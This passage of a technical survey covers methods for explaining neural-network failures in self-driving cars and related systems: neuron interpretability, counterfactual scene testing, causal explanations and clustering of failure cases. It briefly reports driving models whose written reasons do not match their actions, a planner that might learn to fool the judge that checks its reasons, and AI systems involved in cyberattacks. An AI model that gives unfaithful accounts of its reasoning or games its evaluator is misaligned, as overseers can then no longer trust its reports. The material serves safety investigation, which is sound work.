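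The method has two weaknesses that matter for an investigation. The formula drops the sign of each change, so it shows how strongly an entry affected a score but not whether the entry raised or lowered the score. The dictionary also only approximates the original numbers. The 256-entry version captured 99.5% of their variation, and the network's driving score with it in place was 0.497. A 1,024-entry version captured less of the variation, 99.2%, but the driving score was 0.552. What a dictionary leaves out can evidently affect the driving, so investigators should check that the failure still happens with the dictionary in place.

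### The dispute over readable neurons

Motzkus and Bernhard used a dictionary because they accepted the long-held view that single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping directions. An investigator who found that neuron active in a failed run could not tell from its activation whether the network had detected a cat face or the front of a car.

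Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish this view, challenged it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that most neurons are readable and that researchers misinterpreted the classic examples. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

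Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the network's design. He retrained the network with later improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

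In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then ran more detailed tests on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each run they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. Tigges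 and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

Researchers outside Goodfire had found similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons could describe a language model's calculations as compactly as a learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and added the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

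Critics doubt that understanding individual neurons is enough to understand a network. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models at less than 0.01%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that each step needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to an investigator, who has to work out what those neurons did together.

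The evidence for readable neurons is strong enough that an investigator should examine them before training a dictionary. But that evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, and a network that finds pedestrians in video or plans a path may be different. Cammarata's results also suggest that readability depends on a network's design, so a detector with an older design could be much harder to read. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that when a model's design is unpublished, nobody outside the company that built it knows whether the findings hold. This would include the models in most robotaxis.

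Averages over ordinary inputs can also hide the cases that matter after an accident. If every input starts with the same prediction error and switching off weak activations affects only one input in 100, an average rise of 2.9% in error means a rise of 290% for that input. That input might show a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

### Comparing failing runs with correct ones

An investigator can also look for neurons that behave differently when the network fails, without first naming any concepts. Comparing groups of runs can avoid the earlier problem with the two-unit detector, where the unit that seemed responsible depended on which successful run the failure was compared with. Units A and B each average 0.05 over the two missed pedestrians, whose contrasts were 0.2 and 0.3, and 0.15 over the two for whom the car braked. This correctly suggests that the car misses people when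 both units are weak.

DeepProv, built by Ben Hmida and colleagues, records runs of a whole network as graphs and compares how often and how strongly each neuron is active on normal and adversarial inputs. A second network, trained on these graphs, distinguished normal from adversarial runs with 99% accuracy. An attribution method then marks the neurons and connections that the second network relied on.

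Ben Hmida and colleagues tested DeepProv on small classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs and malicious software. For one attack on the digit classifier, about 98% of the neurons DeepProv marked as influential were influential only on attacked pictures.

To see whether the differences mattered, they moved the activations of selected neurons back to values typical of normal inputs and switched off neurons that had been active only under attack. The digit classifier's accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 5.9% to 73.1%, while its accuracy on normal ones fell only from 97.7% to 97.1%. They intended the change as a repair, but the result is also good evidence that these neurons had helped cause the errors.

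The changes worked against a different attack only in some cases. Those that Ben Hmida and colleagues derived from three other attacks raised the digit classifier's accuracy against the first attack to between 71% and 74%, but those from another two raised it only to about 9%. An explanation of one kind of failure may therefore not hold for another. They also did not test a driving network, and deliberate attacks may leave clearer traces than shadows or unusual pedestrians do. The comparison needs many failing runs, whereas a crash provides one short recording. Investigators could create variations of the recorded scene, but would have to check that the network failed on each one for the same reason.

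### Reasons that driving models write

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene, such as "slow down to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and produces a planned path. After a crash, an investigator could read this text in seconds and explain it to a court more easily than a list of neurons.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reason a model writes affects the path it plans. They edited the reason and had the model plan again from the same pictures. Some edits deleted the reason. Others changed the decision in it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or inserted a decision from another scene. Any change of wording might alter the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

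This table shows how many metres each edit moved the path on average, beyond the effect of the paraphrase. The last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras, for scale. Manalu and colleagues tested ORION on a different set of scenes from the other three.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
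| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Changing ORION's written decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the content. Manalu and colleagues call the connection between its text and its path weak, because even the most effective edit moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That is a severe standard, since a model without camera images has very little information to use. The same edit moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, which could easily determine whether a car hits a cyclist.

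They also checked whether each model's original reason matched its own path. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because a car that moves right within its lane still ends up to the left if the road bends that way. Changing the content of AutoVLA's reasons had little effect on its paths, so a reason that matches the path need not be its cause. Alpamayo-1.5's path did respond to changes in the text, even though its original text did not reliably indicate the direction it took.

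In another test, Manalu and colleagues took the object a model had named in its reason, erased it from the camera images, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so the text depended on what the cameras showed. But the path did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

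Other studies disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasons affect its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that they had no measurable influence on its path and called such reasons "functionally decorative". *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) used VLADriveBench, a test in a driving simulator, and found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasons did shape its actions but ORION's did not. Both results agree with those of Manalu and colleagues. The studies used different scenes and edits, which may explain the conflict. An investigator would therefore have to repeat the test on the scene and software version involved in the crash.

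A driving model can give a fluent reason for an action that it actually took for a different reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Training can then make each output good separately. Suppose such a model used a car ahead as a clue to a red light, as GTRS may do. If people had written "slowing for the red light" for similar training scenes, the model could learn to write that too. The sentence would sound right and often be true of the scene, but the model would be slowing because of the car ahead.

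Writing out long reasons also takes too long for real-time driving, so developers may train a model with written reasons and then have it drive without writing any. An investigator could ask such a model for a reason after a crash, but that text would not have been part of the original decision.

Developers can try to train a model to give reasons that match its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trained a driving planner on about 100,000 scenes, rewarding it both for an accurate path and for a reason that a second model judged faithful. This could make the reasons more useful, but the planner might learn to write ones that only look faithful to the second model. *Drive the Thoughts* considers checking whether the reasons match the path while the car is driving, which is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a truck to pass,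 while the path is only a list of positions.

### Use in real investigations

The clearest public examples of these methods in real investigations involve language models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. The team looks inside the models partly because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its decision. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

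No comparable public case involving a car, an aircraft or a medical device has turned up. In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB used vehicle records and the labels and predicted paths that Uber's software gave to what it detected. That software did not write reasons. The public account of the San Francisco crash relies on similar evidence, although the redacted pages of Exponent's report may contain more. Companies may also examine neurons or written reasons after a failure without publishing what they find.

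## Changing the scene and running it again

Investigators who cannot see inside a network can still learn a lot about a failure if they can run the software. In counterfactual testing, they rebuild the event in a simulator, change something in it, and run it again to see whether the failure still happens. Unlike a plain log replay, this can show what caused the failure. For example, to test whether the wing's shadow caused the runway system's afternoon failures, an engineer could remove only the shadow from a simulated run. If the aircraft then stayed near the centre line, the shadow was a cause of that failure, regardless of how the network had processed it.

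### Removing one thing at a time

The simplest approach is to remove each object in turn. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, a network that plans a car's speed and path from a list of nearby objects. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. Smaller changes could be noise, because just reordering the list changes PlanT's plan slightly.

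The researchers used the results to check attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each object. Engineers often treat these weights as a ranking of importance. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, a method based on the weights found that object 98.3% of the time. On straight multi-lane roads with two relevant objects, it found only 48.6% of them. In one scene at a junction, the method picked the vehicle directly ahead, which made no difference to the plan, and missed the one crossing the car's path.

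Removing one object at a time can miss a cause when another cause would have had the same effect. In an example from Elimelech and colleagues, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match is enough to start a fire. By Lewis's test, neither arsonist caused the fire, because the other's match would have burned the forest anyway. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, both arsonists count as causes, because if either match had been missing, the fire would have depended on the other.

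### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, apply actual causality to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. In their account, engineers need one kind of explanation to reproduce a crash, whether to study it or to create more examples of it, and another to learn what would have avoided it.

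Their model gives every obstacle a switch, which is 1 if the obstacle is on the track and 0 if it is not. The outcome O is 1 if the run ends in the same type of failure as the original, meaning the car hits the same obstacle, and 0 otherwise. M is the model of this scene, u₀ is the empty track, and u₁ is the original scene with every obstacle present. ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the setting before it.

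A set of obstacles V is a sufficient explanation if it meets two conditions:

1. (M, u₀) ⊨ [V ← 1](O = 1). Putting only these obstacles on the empty track reproduces the crash.
2. No smaller set within V meets condition 1, so every obstacle in V is needed.

A set V is a necessary explanation if it meets two different conditions:

1. (M, u₁) ⊨ [V ← 0](O = 0). Removing these obstacles from the original scene prevents the crash.
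2. No smaller set within V meets condition 1, so removing only some of them is not enough.

In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. These are the results with different obstacles on the track:

| Obstacles on the track | Does the same crash happen? |
| --- | --- |
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

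Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are 1, 5 and 6. If an engineer found only the first set and removed obstacle 3, the car would still crash because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 would remain. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, so they are a necessary explanation, although the two alone would not cause it. When a failure has several sufficient causes, removing one does not prevent the failure. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses, which continued after a software fix, may be an example.

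Obstacle 3 is still a cause in a sense some lawyers use. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Obstacle 3 qualifies because obstacles 5 and 6 do not reproduce the crash unless obstacle 1 or 3 is also present. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with actual causality.

Engineers cannot reliably work out one kind of explanation from the other. Obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient sets, so removing it alone might also prevent the crash. Engineers would have to run the scene without it to find out, because the car steers differently whenever the scene changes, and there may be other sufficient sets. Removing obstacle 6 obviously prevents a collision with it, but Yaacov and colleagues set that answer aside as uninteresting.

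The definition of a necessary explanation has a weakness when the goal is a safe car, because O is also 0 if the car misses obstacle 6 but hits another obstacle. Elimelech and colleagues show a similar case, in which removing one obstacle led to a different crash. An investigator should therefore check how the changed run ended, as well as whether the original crash disappeared.

### Making the search manageable

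A scene with 19 obstacles has 2^19, or 524,288, possible combinations of obstacles, and testing each one takes a simulation run. To shorten the search, both papers estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, a measure from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, which illustrates it with an election. If someone wins 6–5, one of the winner's voters could have changed the result by switching, so each of them has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, six voters would have had to switch, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. For obstacles, the measure is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that includes the obstacle. Obstacles 1 and 3 would each get 1/2 if the pair were the smallest such explanation for both.

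The search by Yaacov and colleagues starts by removing random sets of obstacles, usually testing 50 sets. It keeps the sets whose removal prevented the crash, discards any that contain a smaller successful set, and uses the rest to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. It then removes obstacles from most to least responsible until the crash disappears. Finally, it tries removing smaller subsets of these obstacles in case some of them didn't matter.

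Elimelech and colleagues had used a similar search for sufficient explanations in June 2026, when they first applied actual causality to cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machines). They added two rules that earlier work on image classifiers had not needed. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensor detected before the crash, because the others cannot have influenced the car's steering. The explanation must also reproduce the same crash, not just any crash.

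The tests covered 32 simulated crashes. With 15 obstacles, checking every set took a median of 1,152 runs. The guided search took 399 when it used 200 runs to estimate responsibilities, and it found equally small explanations, with a median of three obstacles. Skipping the final step cut the runs to 207, but the explanations grew to a median of 7.5 obstacles. Using only 100 runs for the estimates raised the total to 1,261 because the ranking was poorer.

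The October paper tested necessary explanations on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles. It used two simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more detailed MetaDrive, each with its standard neural controller. The search could not remove the obstacle that the car had hit. The guided search needed fewer runs than an exhaustive one in every setting, but the size of the reduction varied greatly. The number of runs fell from 264 to 60 on one wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on a curved MetaDrive track with 19. One narrow LiteRacer track still needed 2,305 runs, which is feasible in a fast simulator but could take too long in one that generates realistic camera images.

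### Looking for the smallest change that succeeds

Other methods look for the smallest change that turns a failing run into a successful one, without asking what caused the failure. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes a tool called DeCaF that does this for signals such as a car's throttle and brake. DeCaF learns from earlier runs which inputs tend to succeed, proposes one close to the failing input, and checks it in the simulator. It also produces a rule, such as keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds, which an engineer may find more useful than a single example.

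The version that fixed failures most often succeeded in 82% of cases on average, in tests on three simulated vehicle systems with 402 failing inputs. But some of its changes were unnecessary. When Ghazal and colleagues undid the changes to one input signal at a time, the necessity score, which measures how often the failure returned, was only 0.55. In their worked example, the engine exceeded its speed limit within the first ten seconds, but two of the three suggested changes come after that, so they probably did nothing to prevent it.

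A necessary explanation can make this kind of search more precise. Yaacov and colleagues spent a third of their simulation runs finding necessary explanations and the rest moving only the obstacles in them. This table shows how often each method avoided the original crash in MetaDrive, with 19 obstacles and 100 runs allowed:

| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
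| Curved | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Straight | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Mixed | 80% | 45% | 50% |

Each figure covers only 20 crashes, but necessary explanations also did best in MetaDrive with larger budgets. In LiteRacer, random changes also succeeded every time, so the only advantage of necessary explanations was that they produced scenes closer to the original. This is partly because the method is designed to leave most obstacles where they were. DeCaF may also have been at a disadvantage, because its developers built it for signals that vary over time rather than for obstacle positions.

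Investigators should use a smallest-change method if they only need one nearby scene that the car handles correctly. To learn which parts of the scene the failure depended on, they have to test whether each change was needed, as a necessary explanation requires.

### When the simulator is wrong

Every result from a changed scene depends on the simulator. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports tests of a small real car on indoor tracks and the same tests repeated in simulation. The tests covered two driving systems, a modular one that found obstacles with a depth sensor and an end-to-end network that used a camera.

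| System and test | Failures on the real track | Failures in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modular, with obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end, in an unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

When given the true positions of the obstacles, the modular system completed all eight real runs, so its failures had come from perception. The simulator had hidden them because its sensor data was cleaner than the real sensor's. Adding virtual obstacles to the real car's sensor data produced the same number of failures as the real track in all three tests. This may be a better way to test a perception failure, but it requires a real car on a track.

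As with log replay, investigators should first check that the unchanged scene reproduces both the crash and the recorded intermediate outputs. It is also worth repeating the test in a second simulator, because earlier comparisons usually could not reproduce one simulator's results in another, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). Researchers often check only some of the ways a simulation should match reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the mismatch between the two, and only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

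Even one simulator can give different results for the same scene, for the same reasons as a log replay or because the software makes random choices. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites earlier work that found such variation in up to 74% of tests in some driving set-ups. Suppose a crash happens in 60% of runs of an unchanged scene. If an engineer removes an obstacle that has no effect and runs the scene once, there is a 40% chance that the car will get through safely and the obstacle will look like a cause. Five safe runs in a row would be much stronger evidence, because they would happen only about 1% of the time if the obstacle had no effect.

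Valle and colleagues deal with this by repeating runs and comparing the results statistically. Their method is a form of delta debugging, which shortens a failing input until removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear. The shortened input resembles a sufficient explanation. In tests on a lift system, a mobile robot and a robot arm, the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that added random variation.

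Learned simulators can also leave out events that happened later in the recorded drive. A driving world model is a network that generates video of what a car's camera would see after a chosen action. Developers have presented such models as able to answer "what if" questions about recorded drives. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that the usual method gives the model only the video from before the action changes. If another car pulled out of a side street after that moment, the input doesn't show it, and the model may generate a convincing video of an empty road.

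Pearl set out three steps for answering the question properly. The first, abduction, is to infer from the whole recording what the world was like, including the car in the side street. The second, action, is to change what the investigator's car does, and the third, prediction, is to work out what follows. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 186 cases in the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same world to get the true answer. On a scale where 0 matches a world without the event and 1 matches the true answer, the models scored 0.38 and 0.31. Carrying the recorded images over to the new camera position raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67. The tests covered only one second after the change and assumed that other road users would not react to it.

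### Choosing what may change

In both papers on actual causality, the obstacles stand still and moving one has no effect on the others, whereas road users affect one another. In the San Francisco crash, oncoming traffic blocked the woman's way, so she stopped in front of the Nissan. If an engineer deleted the oncoming cars but kept her recorded movements, as a log replay would, the Nissan would still hit her, wrongly suggesting that the oncoming traffic had made no difference. Elimelech and colleagues plan to extend their model to events that unfold over time, which will make the search harder.

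Someone also has to decide which parts of the scene can change. Both papers keep the shape of the track fixed, so a sharp bend cannot be part of an explanation, even if the car would have passed the same obstacles safely on a straight road. Keeping the track fixed is reasonable for a car that has to drive on existing roads, but a city deciding whether to redesign a junction would want to vary its shape.

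Companies make similar choices when they use counterfactuals to defend their cars. Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the original drivers with its own software, one at a time. In another study, Waymo counted 47 contacts between its cars and other road users or objects, but 29 happened only in simulations of what the car would have done if its operator had not taken over.

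On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the model changes only how the driver reacts once the child is visible. A careful driver might have slowed earlier, because children were arriving at school and several vehicles were double-parked. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution.

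A rough calculation supports Koopman's point. Stopping distance under steady braking grows with the square of the speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, just under 16². The distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have been enough to stop a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same place, before it reached the child. Waymo's comparison may be correct for a human driving at 17 mph, but the result depends on that speed.

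### From the scene to the network

A sufficient or necessary explanation identifies things in the scene but not the fault in the software. An engineer who knows that obstacles 1 and 3 mattered still doesn't know why. The network may have misjudged the gap between the car and each of them, or steered around either one so sharply that the car could not recover in time for obstacle 6. Those faults could produce the same table of results but need different repairs.

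Engineers still get a pair of very similar scenes, only one of which ends in the crash. If they have access to the weights, they can use the pair for activation patching, to look for where in the network the decision went wrong.

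## From one failure to the class it belongs to

Comparing two nearly identical scenes, only one of which ends in a crash, can help engineers find a fault, but it doesn't show how many other scenes would also end in a crash. To find out, engineers need to describe the failure class, the set of situations in which the system fails for the same reason.

Suppose a camera in a car checks whether the driver is watching the road, and its network misjudges one picture. The driver is in low light with her head turned away, wearing a scarf and earrings. Engineers can't tell from one picture which of these things mattered. If they learn that the network fails in low light when the head is turned more than 60 degrees, they can estimate how often those conditions will occur together. If the light is low 10% of the time, heads turn that far 2% of the time and the two are unrelated, the conditions coincide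 0.2% of the time, or about seven seconds in every hour. Engineers can also collect more pictures of this kind for retraining, or add a second camera.

Average accuracy can hide a class of failures. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) tested a network that correctly judged the direction of a person's gaze in 96% of simulated pictures. But the simulator rarely turned the head fully to one side, a position in which one eye is barely visible, so failures there hardly affected the average. Engineers must identify such situations to meet car safety standards, and they usually do so by looking through the failing pictures one at a time.

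### Grouping the failures

Fahmy and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, built a tool called HUDD to sort failing pictures into groups that are likely to share a cause. They worked with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. HUDD first calculates heatmaps for the layers inside the network, scoring each neuron for how much it contributed to the wrong answer. It then measures how far apart the heatmaps of each pair of pictures are:

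distance(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of neuron i for the two pictures. If a layer had only two neurons, three pictures might have the scores (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7). The first two are 0.14 apart, while the third is 1.0 from the first and 0.86 from the second. The first two therefore probably belong together.

HUDD starts with every picture in its own group and keeps merging similar groups. It uses the number of groups beyond which splitting them would barely make them more uniform. It repeats this for every layer of the network and keeps the result from the layer with the most uniform groups. An engineer then looks at a few pictures from each group and works out what they have in common.

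In 2022 the Luxembourg group published a second tool, SAFE, which doesn't need access to the failing network. SAFE uses a separate network, already trained on everyday photographs, to describe each picture, and shortens the description to 256 numbers (*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, 2022). A clustering method called DBSCAN then groups pictures whose descriptions lie close together in dense regions, so groups can have any shape, and sets isolated pictures aside. SAFE took 2.5 to 3.5 minutes to form its groups, compared with 16 to 65 minutes for HUDD (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, *SAFE*, 2024).

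This table compares the two tools on three tasks. SAFE's figures are medians over ten separately trained networks, so its sets of failure-causing images differed slightly from HUDD's.

| Task | Failing pictures (HUDD) | Groups, HUDD | Groups, SAFE | Groups with a plausible cause, HUDD | Groups with a plausible cause, SAFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 25 | 86% | 86% |
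| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 26 | 57% | 100% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 24 | 88% | 90% |

To decide what counted as plausible, the researchers listed simulator settings at which they expected errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two labels. A group passed if its pictures varied much less than usual in one of these settings and their average for that setting was close to a listed value. Passing is good evidence that an engineer would notice something relevant. But the researchers did not run a counterfactual test, in which they would have changed the shared setting to see whether the failures disappeared.

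Both tools also use their groups to choose new pictures for retraining, which raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points with HUDD and up to 35% with SAFE.

### How a grouping goes wrong

Failures on similar pictures can have different causes. The wing's shadow probably explains the afternoon failures of the runway system that He and colleagues tested, but the system also did worse before 9 a.m., when the pictures were darker. An engineer who grouped both under "poor light" might brighten the pictures, which could help in the early morning but not remove the shadow. Grouping failures by outcome has the same weakness. In another test by He and colleagues, nearly all the failed runs ended with the aircraft off the runway, but one ended at the start because the aircraft had run out of fuel.

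The opposite mistake is to separate failures that share a cause. IEE's gaze network had labels for eight directions but none for an eye looking straight ahead. It labelled some of these eyes "top centre" and others "top left", so engineers who grouped failures by the network's incorrect label would have split them up. HUDD put the straight-ahead eyes in one group and separated them from other images wrongly labelled "top centre", in which the gaze was close to the border with "top right".

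Nobody knows the true causes of ordinary failures, so it is hard to say how often a tool makes these mistakes. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, therefore planted the causes themselves. They took pictures that six networks handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by adding blur, darkness, sunglasses or a hand across the face. They mixed these pictures with ordinary failures and tried 99 combinations of grouping methods on them. They measured each group's purity, the share of its pictures that have the group's most common planted cause. They counted a planted cause as found if at least 90% of the pictures in some group had it.

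The combination Attaoui and colleagues recommend, a modified version of SAFE, had an average purity of 94.3% and found 28 of the 29 planted causes. However, it divided those 28 causes among 174 groups, about six for each cause. Methods that produced only 18 to 24 groups found 15 to 20 of the causes. Attaoui and colleagues prefer the longer list because an engineer can recognise duplicates more easily than notice a missing cause. This makes sense for finding failures, but treating each of the 174 groups as a failure class would define the classes far too narrowly. Retraining on one group might then leave five other groups with the same cause unfixed.

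The recommended method found causes that accounted for at least about 18% of the failing pictures 100% of the time, but found rarer causes only 85% of the time. No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failing pictures. The failures that matter most after an accident may well have causes this rare, because engineers have usually dealt with the common ones before release.

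Heatmap-based methods had trouble with changes that affect the whole picture. Two blurred faces could produce different heatmaps if one had a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes, so those methods might put them in different groups even though blur caused both failures.

### From groups to rules

Even when a group is correct, an engineer may notice that every head is turned left but miss that the light always comes from one side. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues built a third tool, SEDE, which automatically describes what the images in a group have in common (*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, 2022). It starts with HUDD's groups of real photographs and uses a simulator that can draw faces with chosen head angles, lighting and other settings.

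For each group, SEDE runs three searches. The first generates varied faces whose heatmaps place them in the group. The second finds similar faces on which the network fails, and the third finds, for each failing face, a very similar face that the network handles correctly. Each is an evolutionary search that changes and combines the settings of the best faces so far. A rule-learning program then looks for settings that separate the failing faces from the correct ones. In the paper's example, the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees to one side, or turned more than 30 degrees and tilted more than 60.

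The close neighbours keep irrelevant details out of the rule. If every failing face happened to have blue eyes, a program given only failures might include eye colour in the rule. A blue-eyed face that the network handles correctly shows that eye colour alone isn't enough to cause a failure.

SEDE produced rules for 26 of HUDD's 31 groups on three networks. To check them, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new faces that matched each rule. They also generated more faces from the rules, retrained the networks on them and tested the result on real photographs. The table gives the accuracy at each stage:

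| Network | Random simulated faces | Faces matching a rule | Real photographs, before retraining | Real photographs, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head position, simple simulator | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% | 51.7% | 56.2% |
| Head position, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% | 51.0% | 69.7% |
| Facial landmarks, simple simulator | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% | 80.1% | 86.1% |

The rules vary a lot in quality. For one rule, the network got only 6.2% of the matching faces right, so that rule must come close to fully describing a failure class. For another, it got 79.8% right, so that rule is either too broad or missing a condition. A rule also can't include a feature that the simulator doesn't draw. SEDE failed on one group whose common feature may have been jewellery, because the simulated faces never wore any.

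Retraining raised accuracy by 4.5, 18.7 and 6.1 percentage points. Retraining on the same number of random simulated faces lowered accuracy for two of the three networks, so the rules did help. The size of the gains is less certain, because the test photographs for head position all showed the same person, and Fahmy and colleagues kept the best of three retrained networks according to its score on the test photographs. SEDE is also slow, with searches taking about 80 hours with the simple simulator and 400 with the detailed one.

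Work from 2025 and 2026 relies more on the network's own neurons and less on a simulator. DeepProv compares neurons in failing and normal runs, while feature-guided analysis links neurons to features that people can name. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga et al., 2026) describes the second method. Engineers label pictures by whether a feature is present, record the neurons' activations, and train a decision tree to predict the label from the activations. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94, the feature is present".

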